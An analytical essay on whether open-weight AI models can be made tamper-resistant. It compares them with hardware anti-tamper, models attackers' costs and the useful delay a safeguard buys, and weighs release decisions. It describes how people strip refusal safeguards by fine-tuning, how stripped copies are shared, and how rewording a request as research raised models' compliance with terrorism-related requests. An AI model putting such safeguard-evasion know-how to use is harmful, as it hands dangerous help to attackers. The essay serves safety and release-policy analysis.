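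1. Anti-tamper relies on a secret the captor lacks or on a component that reacts to the captor.
2. Published weights contain neither.
3. Protection must therefore lie in the cost of changing the weights or in what the model never learned.
4. The attacker chooses the budget after release, can retry on unlimited copies and can share one success with everyone.
5. A developer can therefore make only bounded claims about cost.

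### Secrets, reactions and scarce samples

Many devices rely on a secret or a reaction for protection. A GPS receiver needs next month's key, and a nuclear weapon disables itself after too many wrong codes. But the opaque coating that Huber and Scott describe has no key or sensor, and protects the circuit underneath only by making it hard to reach without damaging it.

The coating works largely because a captor has few chips to practise on. Someone with one captured missile may destroy its chip at the first attempt and learn little, but with ten thousand identical chips they could perfect a method even if they ruined most of them. The first step of the argument should therefore be that anti-tamper relies on a secret, a reaction or a limited supply of samples. This correction strengthens the argument, because anyone can make unlimited copies of published weights.

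Leaving a component out requires none of these things. A captor can't extract uranium armour from a tank built without it. The equivalent for an AI model is something it never learned, which the argument allows for.

### What published weights contain

Once a captured radio has erased its key, the captor cannot try again. Self-destruction defences such as SEAM resemble hardware components that react to tampering, but the attacker holds the weights that cause the reaction and can return to the original file after a failed attempt.

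Obfuscated software could also, in principle, keep a secret from the person who runs it, because the theorem of Barak and colleagues leaves this possibility open for some programs. Today's schemes are far too slow for a large model, so published weights cannot currently keep secrets this way, but a much faster scheme could change that.

A developer could also encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can run them. These weights do contain a secret, but the argument applies only to weights that people can run and alter without permission.

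### Costs outside the weights

Someone who strips a model's safeguards still has to run it. At two bytes each, 2.8 trillion weights fill 5.6 terabytes, far more than a home computer can handle. In the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026), Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, discusses a model of this size and calls the difficulty "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property". If somebody hosts a stripped version in a permissive country, others will need only an account to use it.

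The third step therefore leaves out the cost of running the model, which can be a real obstacle for a while. It also leaves out defences outside the model, such as repairing vulnerable software or controlling dangerous materials. These defences may well matter more than anything a developer can do to the weights, but a developer can't count them as properties of its model.

Attackers may not need to change the weights. Hadley's organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests related to terrorism. The models complied with 17 per cent of requests when the stated purpose was to cause harm, and 42 per cent when it was research and the technical content was the same. Two models whose safeguards other people had already removed complied with 89 and 100 per cent.

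Perfect tamper resistance would preserve only the safeguards a model already has, and these results suggest that many are weak. The test was also easy on the safeguards, with a single question and no follow-up. An attacker can take the easiest route to harmful help, and for many of these requests that was to use a different sentence in the prompt.

Leaving knowledge out avoids this weakness unless the user can supply the missing material. Human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field, so a model that never learned a subject may also be worse at finding hazardous material about it. As far as Casper and colleagues know, nobody has tested this directly in large models. If it is true, filtering gives more protection than the absence of a few memorised facts would provide alone.

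### A budget chosen after release

Like an attacker of published model weights, a missile's captor can decide how much to spend on breaking in after the designer has finished. But breaking into one missile does not open others of the same type unless they share a secret such as a key. With published weights, one successful attacker can share the result with everyone.

Suppose the first attacker spends *B* to remove a safeguard, and *n* people then use the result, each paying *c* to copy and run it. The average cost per person is

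*B*/*n* + *c*.

If a safeguard costs $1 million to remove, a single user would pay the full amount, but 10,000 users sharing the cost would pay only $100 each.

CTC Sentinel reports that people have removed the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release, and that the stripped versions already circulate on the same public websites as the originals. Researchers have also demonstrated targeted removal of safeguards on Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

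The argument requires only one capable person to share their work, but the attacker's advantage may still be smaller than this suggests. Stripping a model can damage it, and Hadley concedes that the process is uncertain for the largest models. Some successful attackers also won't share their work, since an intelligence service, for example, has little reason to publish.

Suitable training data may also be scarce, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can hold attackers back. It probably depends on the attacker's goal. Getting a model to stop refusing takes very little data, so scarcity offers little protection against that. Teaching a filtered model a weapons technique that few people understand could take expert material that is hard to find. Scarcity is therefore a better argument for filtering the training data than for refusal training. But once one team has collected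 the material and trained the model on it, they can share that model with others.

Finally, even a modest barrier can stop people with no skill, which is useful, particularly if Hadley is right to worry most about individuals who radicalise themselves online. The protection lasts until somebody posts an unprotected copy that such people can find and use.

### Bounds on cost

Like makers of safes, ciphers and missiles, developers of tamper-resistant models can make only bounded claims, but the evidence for those bounds differs. Cryptographers can count the possible keys and point to decades of failed attacks on a standard cipher, and smartcard evaluators have an agreed way to score an attacker's effort. The evidence for a model's safeguard is usually a small number of failed attacks, often carried out by the safeguard's designers.

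The argument also doesn't show that the bound must be low. The theorem of Rosati and colleagues limits defences that work by slowing training down, but another kind of defence might make tampering cost nearly as much as training a new model. A stronger defence than that would be pointless, because the attacker would train a new model instead. Nobody has yet shown a defence that brings the cost of tampering close to that level.

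### How much delay a safeguard buys

Casper and colleagues observe that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Suppose 5,000 steps take half an hour and cost $30. A defence that fails after 5,000 steps then delays a prepared attacker by half an hour. Attacking a model a hundred times larger might cost $3,000, which is still cheap for a criminal group.

A longer delay is useful only until someone publishes an equally capable model without protection. If the safeguard lasts *D* days and the unprotected rival arrives after *L* days, the useful delay is

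min(*D*, *L*).

The gap between closed and open models roughly indicates *L* for a developer that publishes a model as good as the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the gap was 93 days on 3 December 2026. That was the time since Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 337 on a broad index of ability, the score of the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Companies may have reached the same level earlier with private models.

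Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. An undated analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests may be the better guide, because developers can't easily train their models on the questions.

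If *L* is 90 days, a safeguard would have to withstand more than 21 million steps of fine-tuning by someone who trains without a break. That is about 4,300 times as much as in the example, and would cost about $130,000. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the evidence, the best resistance that outside testers had confirmed was several hundred steps.

Designers of military hardware work with much longer periods. Huber and Scott apply the same rule when they advise against protecting a custom chip that commercial products will match in three to five years, but their *L* is 12 to 20 times as long as 90 days. A weapon's secrets also lose value as the weapon becomes obsolete, whereas dangerous knowledge may remain useful after the model that supplied it is obsolete.

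A short delay can still be valuable if defenders use it. As with a captured weapon, its value depends on how long the people at risk need to prepare. Three months might be enough to repair many software flaws but is unlikely to be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

Defenders already get some of this time because open models lag behind closed ones. The British and American government institutes that test AI models reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already done so, the best in seven of ten attempts. Anyone defending a similar network could have seen from the closed models' results what open models would soon be able to do. A tamper-resistant safeguard deserves credit only for the time it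 adds to this warning.

### When a rival has no protection

If several open models offer the same harmful ability, an attacker will use the cheapest. Let *U* be the cost of removing a model's safeguards and *R* the cost of running it. The ability then costs

min(*U*<sub>1</sub> + *R*<sub>1</sub>, *U*<sub>2</sub> + *R*<sub>2</sub>, …),

with one term for each model. If one model costs $1 million to unlock and an equally capable rival costs $200, the first developer's work has raised the attacker's cost by nothing.

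Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. According to Raschka, Ergo was the best American open-weight model, with a score of 323 on the same index. Even if Amazon had made Ergo impossible to tamper with, attackers could still have used Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had a higher score and had already been available for 27 days. Amazon's protection would have denied them very little unless Kimi K3.1 Pro was also hard to tamper with or was worse at the task they had in mind.

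In some cases an attacker does not need to remove any safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop software exploits or carry out offensive operations. For those tasks, *U* was zero on the day Moonshot published the weights.

Competing AI companies have no equivalent of the Pentagon's horizontal protection. Each can therefore reasonably say that its own safeguard would achieve little while its rivals have none, and if they all reason this way, none of them will add one.

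A rival open model makes a safeguard pointless only for abilities that the rival has. In another test, the most capable American closed models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none. A company that published weights with that ability could not justify a weak safeguard by saying that Kimi K3 was already available. Tse and colleagues therefore reserve their most intensive checks for open models that surpass the closed ones.

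### Should partial resistance count in favour of release?

Casper and colleagues argue that imperfect safeguards are worth having because each reduces harm or adds information, and several together can do much more. On this view, a release decision should consider the people a safeguard would stop, even if it wouldn't stop everyone. Tse and colleagues point out that releasing a model adds little risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and widely available, but they say most evaluations don't measure added risk systematically.

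Withholding weights also has drawbacks. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal. These are good reasons to want open models, but weaker reasons to publish the most capable ones, since a model small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to need much tamper resistance.

Hadley reaches a stricter conclusion in CTC Sentinel, where he calls a technology "insecure by construction" if a determined individual can remove its protections over a weekend. He wants developers to try to strip their own models' safeguards and publish the results, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the safeguards prove removable and the model is highly capable, he thinks the right response may be a controlled release or no release. He still considers open models a considerable good, and he wants far more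 research on refusals that nobody can remove without destroying the model's abilities.

Weak safeguards could also make risky releases look responsible. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to pass evaluations with superficial protections. Bengio and colleagues, like Wallace and colleagues, add that small increases in risk can accumulate across releases.

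Part of this disagreement comes from treating "attackers" as one group. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on release decisions, recommends listing the groups a release would affect and estimating each group's chance of access with and without the release. It also recommends setting a time horizon for the decision and specifying what would reopen it. The paper counts the friction that safeguards cause as evidence, but assumes sophisticated actors can remove the default safeguards. The table applies this approach, using invented numbers for each group's chance of getting harmful help from an AI model.

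| Group | Developer withholds the weights | Developer publishes protected weights | Someone posts a stripped copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled individuals | 5% | 10% | 60% |
| Skilled criminals | 20% | 70% | 80% |
| A state laboratory | 90% | 95% | 95% |

In this example the safeguard matters a great deal for unskilled people, but only until a stripped copy appears. If that takes two years, the developer can reasonably give the safeguard a lot of weight. If it takes a week, the developer should judge the release almost entirely by the last column. The state laboratory hardly benefits from the release, so its ability to defeat the safeguard is a poor reason to reject it.

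Partial resistance to tampering is therefore a better reason to add a safeguard to a model the developer would publish anyway than to publish one it would otherwise withhold. Adding a safeguard can only help, provided it doesn't damage the model or make people overconfident. Publishing a model that would otherwise be withheld increases everyone's access, and the developer relies on the safeguard to keep that increase small for as long as the model remains dangerous.

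Protection against accidents deserves more credit. Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the protection, from security, where somebody is. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records does not want to remove the refusals and will not look for a way around the defence. A developer can test the claim that refusals survive this kind of use by running ordinary fine-tuning. The claim would still hold if someone deliberately removed the refusals and posted that copy on another website.
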